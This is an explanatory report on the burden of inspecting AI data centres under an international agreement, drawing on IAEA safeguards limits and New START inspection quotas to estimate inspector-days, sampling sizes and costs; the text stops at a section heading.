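# The burden and cost of inspecting AI facilities under an international agreement

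## What an AI inspection involves, and what counts as its burden

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence systems in data centres, which can hold many thousands of accelerators. These are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the heavy computation. If states agreed to limit this work or attach safety conditions to it, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Verification means gathering that evidence, and inspection is the part that requires access to a facility. Arms control has decades of experience with both. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants, others visit chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty.

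No comparable regime for AI is in force, so claims about the burden of one rest on small experiments, engineering estimates, worked examples, or analogies with the older treaties.

The host of an inspection is the company or state that owns or runs the facility. The inspecting party is the state, international body or accredited auditor that checks it. Technical papers often call the host the prover and the inspecting party the verifier. An inspection burdens both parties in money, staff time and lost computing, and it exposes the host's secrets to an outsider.

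### The political position in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

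The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, and their statement contains no inspection plan. Others made the link to inspection. Amodo, an engineering firm building a test installation, argued in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the two countries could both hold back without trusting each other if each could check a few narrow claims, for example that a set of accelerators is only running finished models, not training new ones. Amodo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but independent researchers had reached it earlier.

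Governments have committed themselves to much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By early November, the plan was to share testing methods and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should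 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announcements gives either country a right to enter the other's data centres.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development, drafted more ambitious terms for a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. Their proposal centres on verification because the parties would not trust one another. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published a more cautious paper on the same two countries, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on 24 November 2026. They sort the available methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and find that some are more mature than others. They expect that any arrangement both sides could accept will take more research, testing and contact with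 officials and industry.

### What an inspecting party would check

Under an agreement on AI, an inspecting party would have to find out where the accelerators are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is secretly running others.

The location of the chips is the simplest thing to verify. The host declares how many accelerators it has and where they are, inspectors confirm the declaration, and some form of monitoring then checks that the chips are not moved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the first count could come from the host's own report plus a visit, or from monitoring chip factories.

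Use is harder, because the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Many proposals set a limit on the total arithmetic in a training run, which specialists count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula that a cloud provider would apply to each customer:

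FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

An illustrative site with 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The site could therefore complete a training run of regulated scale in one month of unexplained use, or in ten months if only a tenth of its accelerators were unexplained. Compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe, addresses this possibility. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspecting party tests the register, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

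Checking compliance with some agreements would take more than arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules about the models themselves, such as a duty to pass certain safety tests before wide release. The inspecting party would then have to confirm that the declared training process produced the declared model and that the test results belong to that model.

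Visits to declared sites cannot rule out secret clusters. The IAEA's early safeguards concentrated on inspecting facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald count among the reasons it missed Iraq's clandestine weapons programme. For AI, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through a narrow supply chain than search for hidden buildings. Intelligence agencies and heat imaging could also help. But a determined state could spread one training run over many modest sites, and Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a contribution worth worrying about. If they are right, a regime may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, and lowering the size threshold would bring in more hosts.

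### Means of checking

Visits are the oldest inspection method. Inspectors count chips, look for tampering and talk to staff. Cameras let them check between visits that the racks are still there, so they don't need to return every week.

Other methods attach devices to the hardware. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing between machines, and analysts compare the result with what the host said it was running. Sensors can record power draw, but as Ansari points out, power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Classifiers that combine several such signals have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against a host that disguises its workload. Recomputation is more thorough than taps or sensors. The inspecting party re-runs a random sample of the declared work on machines that both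 sides trust and checks whether the outputs match. A related technique, the memory wipe, overwrites a machine's memory to prove that nothing undeclared remains in it.

Other methods rely on the chips themselves. Some accelerators already contain security features that can prove the chip's identity or confirm which software it loaded. A chip with such a feature can respond to a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server because no signal travels faster than light. Future chips might also count their own operations. Ansari, citing Aarne and colleagues, estimates that such chip-level mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

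Finally, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence rely on people and need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many staff know of a violation and how loyal those staff are. Baker and colleagues treat these three, along with taps, sensors and chip features, as six layers that could each, in principle, verify compliance alone once fully developed. Using several layers would give the inspecting party another chance to detect a violation if one layer fails, but it would also give the host several sets of demands to meet.

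### One visit, from documents to report

Avellar and Grunewald describe a site inspection step by step. They wrote it for US export controls, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, wants to check whether chips sold abroad are still where the buyer promised to keep them. A treaty inspection that counts accelerators could follow much the same steps.

Suppose a host has declared 10,000 accelerators at one site. Before the visit it sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors use these to decide what they need to see. Preparing them takes staff time before anyone enters the building, and a competitor could learn something from the rack map about how the cluster is put together.

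On arrival, the inspectors check their escorts against the list of names to catch impostors. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection, and the schemers put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers. Inspectors who only read the stickers would have counted the replicas as real, so inspectors should also examine the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test uses a cryptographic key to verify the identity of a powered-on chip, but it takes more time.

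Inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers rather than repeat the check 10,000 times. If a share *f* of the accelerators is missing or fake, a sample of *n* finds at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, provided that the check never mistakes a replica for a real accelerator. With 5% missing, 59 checks give a 95% chance of discovery. With 1% missing, it takes about 300. The effort depends on the smallest violation the agreement is meant to catch and on how long each check takes, and hardly at all on the size of the site.

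During the inspection, the team takes photographs stamped with time and place, and screenshots of the matching inventory records. Hosts will dislike this, so managed access rules let them cover sensitive items or route inspectors around them. Under a treaty, the inspectors might also install or service cameras and other devices before leaving. Their report then lists the serial numbers they confirmed, any discrepancies, the host's explanations or proposed corrections, and any recommendation for a further visit.

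After all this, the inspecting party knows where the accelerators are but almost nothing about what they computed last month. To learn that, it would need the host's logs and a way to test them, which means deeper access and either a longer visit or more equipment.

### Intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how much access the inspecting party has to a facility, its equipment and its records, regardless of cost. Avellar and Grunewald divide it into three levels.

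| Grade | Access that the method requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not invasive | Public information, or information the host already reports | Checks of shipping documents; location checks by signal delay |
| Relatively invasive | Limited or remote access to facilities or systems, without continuing access to proprietary operating data | Fixed cameras ("only for setup"); video walkthroughs under an auditor's direction; short-notice requests to send in particular chips |
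| Invasive | Physical entry, or access to sensitive proprietary information about operations | On-site inspections |

The scale works well for sorting methods quickly, but it fits permanent cameras poorly. Avellar and Grunewald present remote video as a cheaper alternative to a visit and count it as relatively invasive only during setup. That is fair for a camera that transmits during scheduled sessions. A camera that runs all year inside a machine hall shows when new racks arrive, who works on them and how the host rearranges its equipment, which looks much like the continuing access to operating data that the middle grade excludes. Over a year, such a camera can intrude more than a team of inspectors does in a day, although one above the loading door reveals far less than one facing the racks.

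Replacing chips is also hard to place on the scale, because the high cost may come with either little intrusion or a lot. Baker and colleagues warn that accelerators with weak security may need replacement before anyone can rely on their built-in features. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 10,000 new accelerators would cost $300 million. The host might then see few inspectors. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, mentions that secure chips would have the advantage of removing the need for ongoing physical access. If the new chips only confirm their location, the host pays a great deal but faces very little intrusion. If they also record every workload for later analysis, they intrude further into the host's business than a visiting inspector could, even where cryptography hides most of the content.

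So a grade for the type of access should come with measures of how long the access lasts and how much an observer could learn from it. The number of visits is a poor substitute for either measure.

### Expense

Avellar and Grunewald weighed three kinds of cost, using judgement rather than a formal model: the money to build and run a mechanism, the compliance burden on private firms, and the difficulty for BIS of putting it in place. These categories suit a single regulator choosing among tools. In a treaty between rivals, it matters more who pays, and idle accelerators may cost more than inspectors' air fares. A more useful division separates the inspecting party's spending, the host's direct spending and the host's lost output, and splits each into one-off installation costs and yearly running costs.

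| | One-off installation | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting party's spending | Designing and buying cameras, taps and trusted machines; training inspectors | Salaries, travel, maintenance, analysis of data |
| Host's direct spending | Cabling, enclosures, record-keeping systems, replacement chips | Escorts, paperwork, electricity for the added equipment |
| Host's lost output | Accelerators standing idle during installation | Accelerators standing idle during checks, or slower because of monitoring |

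Figures not broken down by column are easy to misread. Avellar and Grunewald took their cost of location checks from Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, as did Ansari. Avellar and Grunewald report less than $1 million for developing the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers that send the signals, which comes to between $13 million and $63 million over five years. Ansari reports less than $1 million for set-up and maintenance together over several years. Both are engineering estimates, and a reader who saw only one would have a very different idea of the cost from a reader who saw only the other.

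The rows matter because costs can move between them. BIS has a small budget for its task, and Avellar and Grunewald think the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would still leave a gap. They therefore favour methods in which exporters or accredited private auditors do much of the work. This reduces the burden on the public budget, but the work still has to be done, and companies would probably pay for a good part of it. An international inspectorate short of money would also be tempted to shift work to others, and its published budget would then understate what the regime costs.

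### Ready now, and hard to scale

Researchers seem to disagree about physical inspection. Scher and Thiergart, and also MIRI, say it could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up security cameras. Avellar and Grunewald consider site inspections effective but costly, and best reserved for high-risk cases. Ansari surveys 20 hardware-level mechanisms, and physical inspection is the only verification method among them that he gives the top grade, "currently deployable". He adds that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

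An inspection method can be ready to use for a single visit without being scalable to a whole programme. A competent team with existing equipment could count the accelerators in a cooperative data centre next month. Monthly visits to 300 data centres (a number chosen only for illustration) would require staff for 3,600 visits a year, and each host would still have weeks between visits to move equipment.

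Whether an inspection is feasible today also depends on what it has to establish. Counting chips needs no new technology. The highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and Ansari quotes Brundage and colleagues' judgement that it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

The underlying disagreement is about what states would accept. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet, and they say they are assuming substantial political will. States with that will can start a treaty early by accepting more labour and intrusion, while others have to wait for methods that need less access. Avellar and Grunewald propose reducing visits by running signal-delay checks continuously, corroborating them occasionally with video, and sending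 inspectors only to high-risk sites or when something looks wrong. However, Ansari rates the software version of these checks as near-term rather than deployable, and delay checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to start with human inspectors, and the first thing to measure would be how much of their time inspections take.

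## Inspector-days and the IAEA's limits on inspection effort

The IAEA has limited its inspectors' time by formula for decades, so it offers a unit for measuring inspection effort and a record of how that unit works in practice. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sign agreements that let the agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use, through checks called safeguards. The model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, covers what a state must report, where inspectors may go and how much routine inspection they may do in a year.

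### Inspector-days, field days and staff-years

The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 defines a man-day, now called an inspector-day, as a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours in total. Three inspectors who spend a morning at a plant use three inspector-days, and one inspector who spends twenty minutes checking a seal uses one. Flights and time spent writing notes at a hotel don't count.

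The agency's yearly statistics use a different unit, the calendar-day in the field. The IAEA's safeguards report for 2019 (IAEA, 2020) defines this as days spent on inspections, checks of a plant's design, and visits under an additional protocol (a supplementary agreement that opens more places and information to inspectors), including the associated travel and rest. If an inspector flies out on Monday, works at one plant on Tuesday and Wednesday, rests on Thursday and flies home on Friday, that counts as one visit, two inspector-days and five calendar-days in the field.

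Even the head of the agency's safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, has blurred the two units. Nuclear Engineering International quotes him as saying that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days "at nuclear facilities" and similar locations in 2023, but the agency's definition of calendar days includes days spent in transit or resting.

In INFCIRC/153, a man-year of inspection is exactly 300 inspector-days. This differs from a staff-year, which is one person's employment for a year, including training, office work and holidays. According to an IAEA brochure, a core group of more than 275 inspectors spends more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 50 days each. At that rate, one man-year of inspection would take up the annual field time of six inspectors, or more than six after subtracting travel and rest from their field days.

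### The ceilings on routine inspection

INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspection by type of facility.

| Type of facility | Yearly ceiling as written | In inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| Any facility with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One routine inspection | No figure in days |
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a man-year | 50 |
| Other facility with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E man-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more |
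| All other facilities | One third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days | 100 + 0.4 × E |

E is the facility's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is greater. Annual throughput is the amount of material that would leave the plant in a year at nominal capacity. Both are measured in effective kilograms, which weight material by how useful it would be for a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the figure is its mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 90% counts as 810 effective kilograms and a tonne of 4% reactor fuel as 1.6. A tonne of natural uranium counts as 0.1.

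A plant that processes plutonium and has an E of 400 has a ceiling of 30 × √400 = 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days a year, or two man-years. Two inspectors could each spend 300 days there, or five could each spend 120. If the plant's E quadrupled, its ceiling would only double, to 1,200 inspector-days.

The 1.5 man-years in the third row are the lowest the ceiling can be, not a minimum amount of inspection. For a plutonium plant with an E of 100, the formula gives 300 inspector-days, but the IAEA may use up to 450. The formula raises the ceiling above 450 only when E exceeds 225. The row also covers more plants than the usual shorthand of "plutonium or highly enriched uranium" suggests, because its threshold is 5% enrichment, while uranium counts as highly enriched only from 20%.

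The ceiling for reactors is a total for the whole state. For a country with ten reactors, it is 500 inspector-days, and the agency can use more of them at one reactor than at another. If the state thinks inspection effort is too concentrated on particular facilities, it can ask for consultations.

These limits apply only to routine inspections. The agency can also make ad hoc inspections, for example to check a state's first declaration or a shipment of material abroad, and special inspections when its information is inadequate. It may make special inspections in addition to the routine allowance, after consulting the state. A host that planned only for the routine maximum could therefore face more inspector-days if the agency called for special inspections.

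### Why effort grows more slowly than material

INFCIRC/153 contains no derivation of the square root, but there are plausible reasons for it. Some of an inspector's work, such as reading the accounts, calibrating instruments and checking seals, hardly depends on how much material a plant holds. Larger plants also tend to handle larger batches, so a plant with twice as much plutonium may not have twice as many items to measure. Finally, inspectors measure random samples, and the sample size depends mostly on how large a missing share they want to be able to detect.

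The sampling argument is weaker than it first appears, because a bomb takes about the same amount of plutonium wherever the plutonium comes from. The IAEA's benchmark is 8 kg, which is 2% of a 400 kg stock but only 0.5% of a 1,600 kg stock. If the items are all the same size, finding the smaller share takes about four times as many measurements, but the square-root formula allows only twice as many inspector-days. Large plants must therefore either be checked less thoroughly or rely more on other measures, such as seals, cameras and careful accounting by the state.

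The agency is supposed to stay below the ceilings where it can, because INFCIRC/153 requires it to keep the number, length and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards allow. How much it inspects depends on, among other things, the form of the material, the quality of the state's accounting system and how independent that system is of the plant operators. The agency may also make some routine inspections unannounced, at random. A state that can't predict the day of an inspection has to keep its records accurate all year, so inspectors get more from each day on site.

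### What the IAEA does in a year

| Year | In-field verifications | Facilities and locations | Days in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,975 | 1,353 | 14,066 |
| 2023 | 3,136 | more than 1,300 | 14,302 |
| 2024 | more than 3,150 | more than 1,380 | – |
| 2025 | nearly 3,000 | – | – |

The 2022 figures are from the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, a summary sheet that separately lists 271 days inspectors spent in quarantine. The 2023 figures for verifications and field days are from an IAEA fact sheet, and the 2024 figures are from the IAEA's annual report. The newest figures are from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which took them from a video the IAEA showed in November.

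The IAEA averaged 10.4 field days per facility or location in 2022, and 4.7 per verification. Using ten days a year as a rule of thumb for data centres would be a mistake.

The total includes travel and rest, so inspectors spend less time than that with access to a facility. The average also combines very different locations, from a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium to a reprocessing plant whose inspection limit is at least 450 inspector-days. If, hypothetically, 1,253 of the 1,353 locations used five days each, the other 100 would average 78.

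Where inspections take place matters even more for AI, because most proposals for an AI agreement focus on the US and China. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have nuclear weapons and accept safeguards voluntarily, on facilities that the agency picks from lists they provide. The average therefore comes mainly from countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and includes little data from inspections in the US and China.

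### From single facilities to whole states

The ceilings date from a time when the agency mainly checked declared material, plant by plant. After the failure in Iraq, its governing board decided between 1991 and 1993 that the agency should verify that declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA 2013). The board also approved earlier reporting of plant designs. The agency later began using environmental samples and satellite images, and additional protocols gave inspectors access to more places.

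The IAEA can inspect a state's declared facilities less intensively once it concludes that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, with no sign of a secret programme. In 2019 it worked on this basis in 67 states for all or part of the year. The reasoning is that material from a declared plant is less useful to a cheating state that has no secret plant to process it in.

The agency now plans inspection effort for each state as a whole. The IAEA (2014) presented this as a change within its existing legal powers, so the old ceilings still stand. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out the current method. Analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as near term, and those of five years or more as long term.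 Inspectors check short routes, and routes through sensitive material such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. The team responsible for the state then chooses the measures and tries to meet several aims in one visit or cover neighbouring plants on the same trip.

By mid-2025 the agency had written or updated such plans for 45 states. The expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, and rose slightly for a few. This is limited evidence that looking at the whole state saves inspectors' time, because the agency had to keep the new method within its existing resources, which ruled out a large increase in visits.

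The equivalent for AI would be to work out how a state could assemble a forbidden training run, and to send inspectors to the sites that offer the quickest way to do it. A large cluster with fast links between its chips would get more attention than the same number of chips scattered among small customers. The saving in inspection effort depends on good information about undeclared clusters, because without it an inspecting party would have little reason to inspect declared sites less.

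### Inspector-days for a chip count

If a share *f* of the declared accelerators is missing or fake, a random sample of *n* finds at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, as before. Solving for *n* gives the number of chips to check for any chosen probability *P*:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

With *f* at 1% and *P* at 95%, the result is 298.1, so inspectors must check 299 chips. At an assumed five minutes per check, the work takes about 25 hours, or just over three eight-hour days. For an inspector working alone, this counts as four inspector-days under the IAEA's definition, because a partial day counts as a full one.

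| Missing share | Chips to check for 95% | Inspector-days at 5 minutes a chip | Chips to check for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.3 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 0.6 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 3.1 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 31.2 | 4,603 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it treats each check as independent, whereas inspectors would not pick the same chip twice. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, 294 checks would be enough to detect that 1% were missing.

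The number of checks is independent of a site's size only if the agreement defines the violation to be detected as a share of the site's chips. If the inspecting party instead wants to detect 100 missing chips at any site, it has to find 1% missing at a site of 10,000 and 0.1% at a site of 100,000. The larger site then needs ten times as many checks and about 31 inspector-days. The IAEA has the same problem with plutonium at large facilities.

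Monthly visits to the 300 data centres in the earlier illustration, at four inspector-days per visit, would take 14,400 inspector-days a year. IAEA inspectors spend about that many days a year in the field for all their work worldwide, and their total already includes travel. Visiting each data centre once a year would take 1,200 inspector-days.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspections under an agreement on large-scale AI development in data centres, including interruptions to facilities, would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate assumes that inspectors check verification features built into the chips, which would greatly reduce the work left to inspectors. Many of these features still need development. The comparison suggests that a regime of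 occasional visits could be acceptable to states, but it is little guide to the cost of one that relies on people to check how the chips are used.

### When the sample misleads

The figure of 299 assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, which is awkward in a machine hall. Chips sit in racks, and it is quicker to open one rack and read everything in it than to walk to 299 separate places. Suppose inspectors instead choose five racks at random and check 60 chips in each, for a total of 300. If the host removed whole racks, and 1% of the racks are gone, the chance of picking one of them is only about 5%. Managed access can cause a similar problem, because if the host may close some rooms to inspectors, the sample covers only the rooms that stay open.

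Inspectors also have to establish that the serial numbers are genuine. If a check exposes a fake only half the time, the detectable share of fakes falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the required sample doubles to 598. If the fakes pass every visual check, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen before the slower cryptographic test. This saves time when forgeries are crude, but if they are good enough to pass the screen, inspectors still have to run the cryptographic test on the full 299 chips.

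The hardest condition to meet is that the host lists all its chips. A sample drawn from the list shows whether the listed chips are present, but it cannot reveal chips the host left off. Inspectors can partly fix this by also choosing racks on the floor and checking their contents against the list. This would expose undeclared chips in the same building, but not in another one.

Even an honest list goes out of date. US export filings record what companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a building today, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% each year. At that rate, a sample of 299 from a year-old list would contain one or two innocent mismatches on average. Each would take time to explain, and a host hiding something could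 give the same explanation.

The same paper proposes sampling chips without a visit. The inspecting party would name particular chips at short notice, and the owner would ship them to a nearby embassy or office within 24 to 48 hours. The paper predicts that this would add little to the ordinary work of swapping failed chips. That is true if the sample is spread over a whole country's stock, since 299 chips is a tiny share of a million, but not if the inspecting party wants the same confidence about every site. Removing 299 chips a year from a site with 10,000 would be more than six times the normal replacement rate. The host's technicians would do that work, so a count of inspector-days at the facility would not include it.

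### What could stand in for E

A ceiling on inspection effort at data centres would need a measure of facility size. Inspectors can count accelerators, but new chips are much faster than old ones, and a thousand chips with fast connections between them are more useful for training than a thousand separate ones. The effective kilogram addresses a similar problem by giving more weight to weapon-usable material. An "effective accelerator" could similarly weight chips by arithmetic speed, memory and networking.

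Another candidate is the amount of computing a site could do in a year, which resembles a nuclear plant's throughput at nominal capacity. This measure would suit an agreement that limits training runs. It also shows why negotiators should be careful about borrowing the square-root rule. The illustrative site with 10,000 accelerators could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days, or 8% of its year. A site ten times as large would need only 0.8% of its year, so the forbidden run would be harder to find in its records, yet a square-root rule would give the site only about three times the inspection effort. The rule makes sense for counting chips by share, but for checking how they are used, it would be safe only if automatic monitoring grew with the site.

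Any measure would become outdated as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chip. Uranium at 90% enrichment, by contrast, is as dangerous now as when the IAEA wrote its formula. Baker suggests that a computing threshold should change as algorithms improve, and the weights in an effective accelerator would have to change too. Negotiators could copy the procedure in INFCIRC/153, which lets the agency and a state agree to amend the maximum figures if the agency's board finds the change reasonable. The factor of 30 has no meaning for data centres, so a new factor would have to come from timed trials.

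### Work that inspector-days leave out

The state has the right to have its representatives accompany IAEA inspectors, provided they don't delay the inspectors' work. A data centre's operator would surely want the same right. If two employees accompanied each inspector, a four-day chip count would take eight days of the host's staff time per inspector, which the count of inspector-days leaves out. INFCIRC/153 requires inspectors to avoid hampering a plant's operation, but the escorts still have to leave their other work.

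Preparing for an inspection takes longer than the inspection itself and is almost continuous. A nuclear plant keeps accounts for every area where nuclear material moves, retains them for at least five years, and supplies the figures for reports that are due within 30 days of the end of any month in which the stock changed. A data centre under a similar rule would have to log every chip that arrives, fails or moves to another hall. Because these accounts make short inspections possible, a regime can reduce inspector-days by requiring better records, but this shifts the burden from the inspecting party's staff to the host's.

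Much of the inspecting party's work happens in offices. IAEA analysts in Vienna compare reports, study satellite images and evaluate each state as a whole. The agency acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, while the number of field verifications fell slightly. An AI inspectorate that spent its time on network records or recomputation would do an even larger share of its work off site, with a few days at the facility to install or collect equipment and then weeks of analysis elsewhere.

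A camera can record all year, but it adds inspector-days only when someone comes to install or service it. The IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025 and checked more than 24,000 seals. Some reactors in the United Arab Emirates now routinely send monitoring data to the agency remotely, which saves trips. Cameras in a data centre could likewise halve the inspector-days while making the regime more intrusive.

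## Inspection quotas and the New START example

The IAEA's ceilings limit how much time inspectors spend at a plant, while an inspection quota limits how many times they may visit. With a quota, the host knows before the year begins the most inspections it could face, and the inspecting party has to choose its targets because it cannot go everywhere. The best-known quota between two rivals was in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from February 2011 to February 2026.

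New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side declared its numbers twice a year and notified the other when weapons moved or changed status. Each side checked the other's declarations by using satellites to look for discrepancies and sending inspectors to selected sites.

### Eighteen visits a year

Under New START, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of Type One and eight of Type Two. The US government explained these rules to the Senate in *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

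| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | Up to 10 | Up to 8 |
| Where | Bases for missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers | Storage, repair, test and training sites; former sites; places where a country scraps or converts weapons |
| What inspectors may check | Numbers and types of weapons at the base; warheads on one chosen missile, or weapons on three chosen bombers | Numbers and types of weapons not deployed; whether a country has really scrapped weapons or closed a site |
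| Time limit | 30 hours at an air base; elsewhere, as long as the warhead count takes, plus up to 24 hours | 24 hours, or 12 to confirm scrapping or conversion |

A team had at most ten inspectors, whose names the host had seen in advance. Only one inspection could take place in a country at a time, but a team could go straight from one site to another, using up a second inspection.

Visits vary widely in what they cover. *Russians visit, confirm Malmstrom ICBM launchers eliminated under treaty* (Turner, 2014) reports that in April 2014 a Russian team at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana checked that the United States had eliminated 18 missile launch sites. The quota therefore needed the limits on team size and hours to keep the burden down. Ten inspectors on site for 24 hours use 30 eight-hour inspector-days, so 18 such visits a year would use 540, slightly more than the IAEA's yearly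 ceiling for a country with ten reactors.

### An inspection from the host's side

Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota has both nuclear missiles and B-52 bombers, so it could expect up to four inspections a year, two for each. Its three-person treaty office kept the base ready, according to *Minot Treaty Compliance Office, ready for foreign inspections* (Minot Air Force Base, 2011). Before the first Russian team came, the staff spent "countless hours writing and practicing plans" and held mock inspections (Hernandez, *First New START inspection a success*, 2011).

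For a Type One inspection of a missile base, the inspecting country told the host country at least 32 hours before landing that a team was coming, without saying where it would go. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the site in writing. The escorts then said how many missiles were there. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were in place, the team could pick another site or fly home without the trip counting against the inspection quota.

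Once the team had named the site, the base had an hour to stop all relevant movement. No missile, or container large enough to hold one, could leave. Silo doors had to stay shut, and nobody could start installing or removing warheads.

The host had 24 hours to bring the inspectors to the site. Minot received its notice on 21 August 2011 and hosted the inspection on 23 August, while it was still recovering from a flood. Ten Russian inspectors arrived with eight escorts from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that handles these visits. Base staff worked alongside them.

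After the inspectors arrived, the base had up to an hour to brief them on safety and tell them in writing how many warheads each missile carried. Only then did the team leader choose one missile for the warhead count and, if the base had declared any silos empty, one of those silos. The restrictions on everything else then ended.

At the chosen silo, the inspectors confirmed the location with a satellite receiver and watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened the door. The crew could remove the missile's front section and prepare it out of sight, but inspectors could watch or seal the exits and look inside the vehicles involved. The crew could also cover the warheads. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from at most five metres away. A second group could check spare missiles in the maintenance building at the same time.

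New START inspections were well-designed managed access. Inspectors learned how many warheads a missile carried but almost nothing about the warheads' design. They couldn't use cameras, so the host took photographs if a question remained unresolved. The two sides then finished a joint report, and the team had to leave the country within 24 hours of returning to its point of entry.

Most of the work at a base took place between inspections. *Russians are coming* (Williams, 2018) quotes the head of the treaty office at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, who calculated that Russia had to inspect a site about every three weeks to use its quota. No base knew when its turn would come, so each had to be ready all year. F.E. Warren still bore part of this burden in July 2023, more than three years after the last real inspections, when it held a three-day rehearsal in which agency staff played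 the Russians. *Mighty Ninety, DTRA conduct mock New START inspection* (Gunsauls, 2023) quotes one of the organisers, who called inspections "a fragile and perishable skill".

### How much of the quota the two sides used

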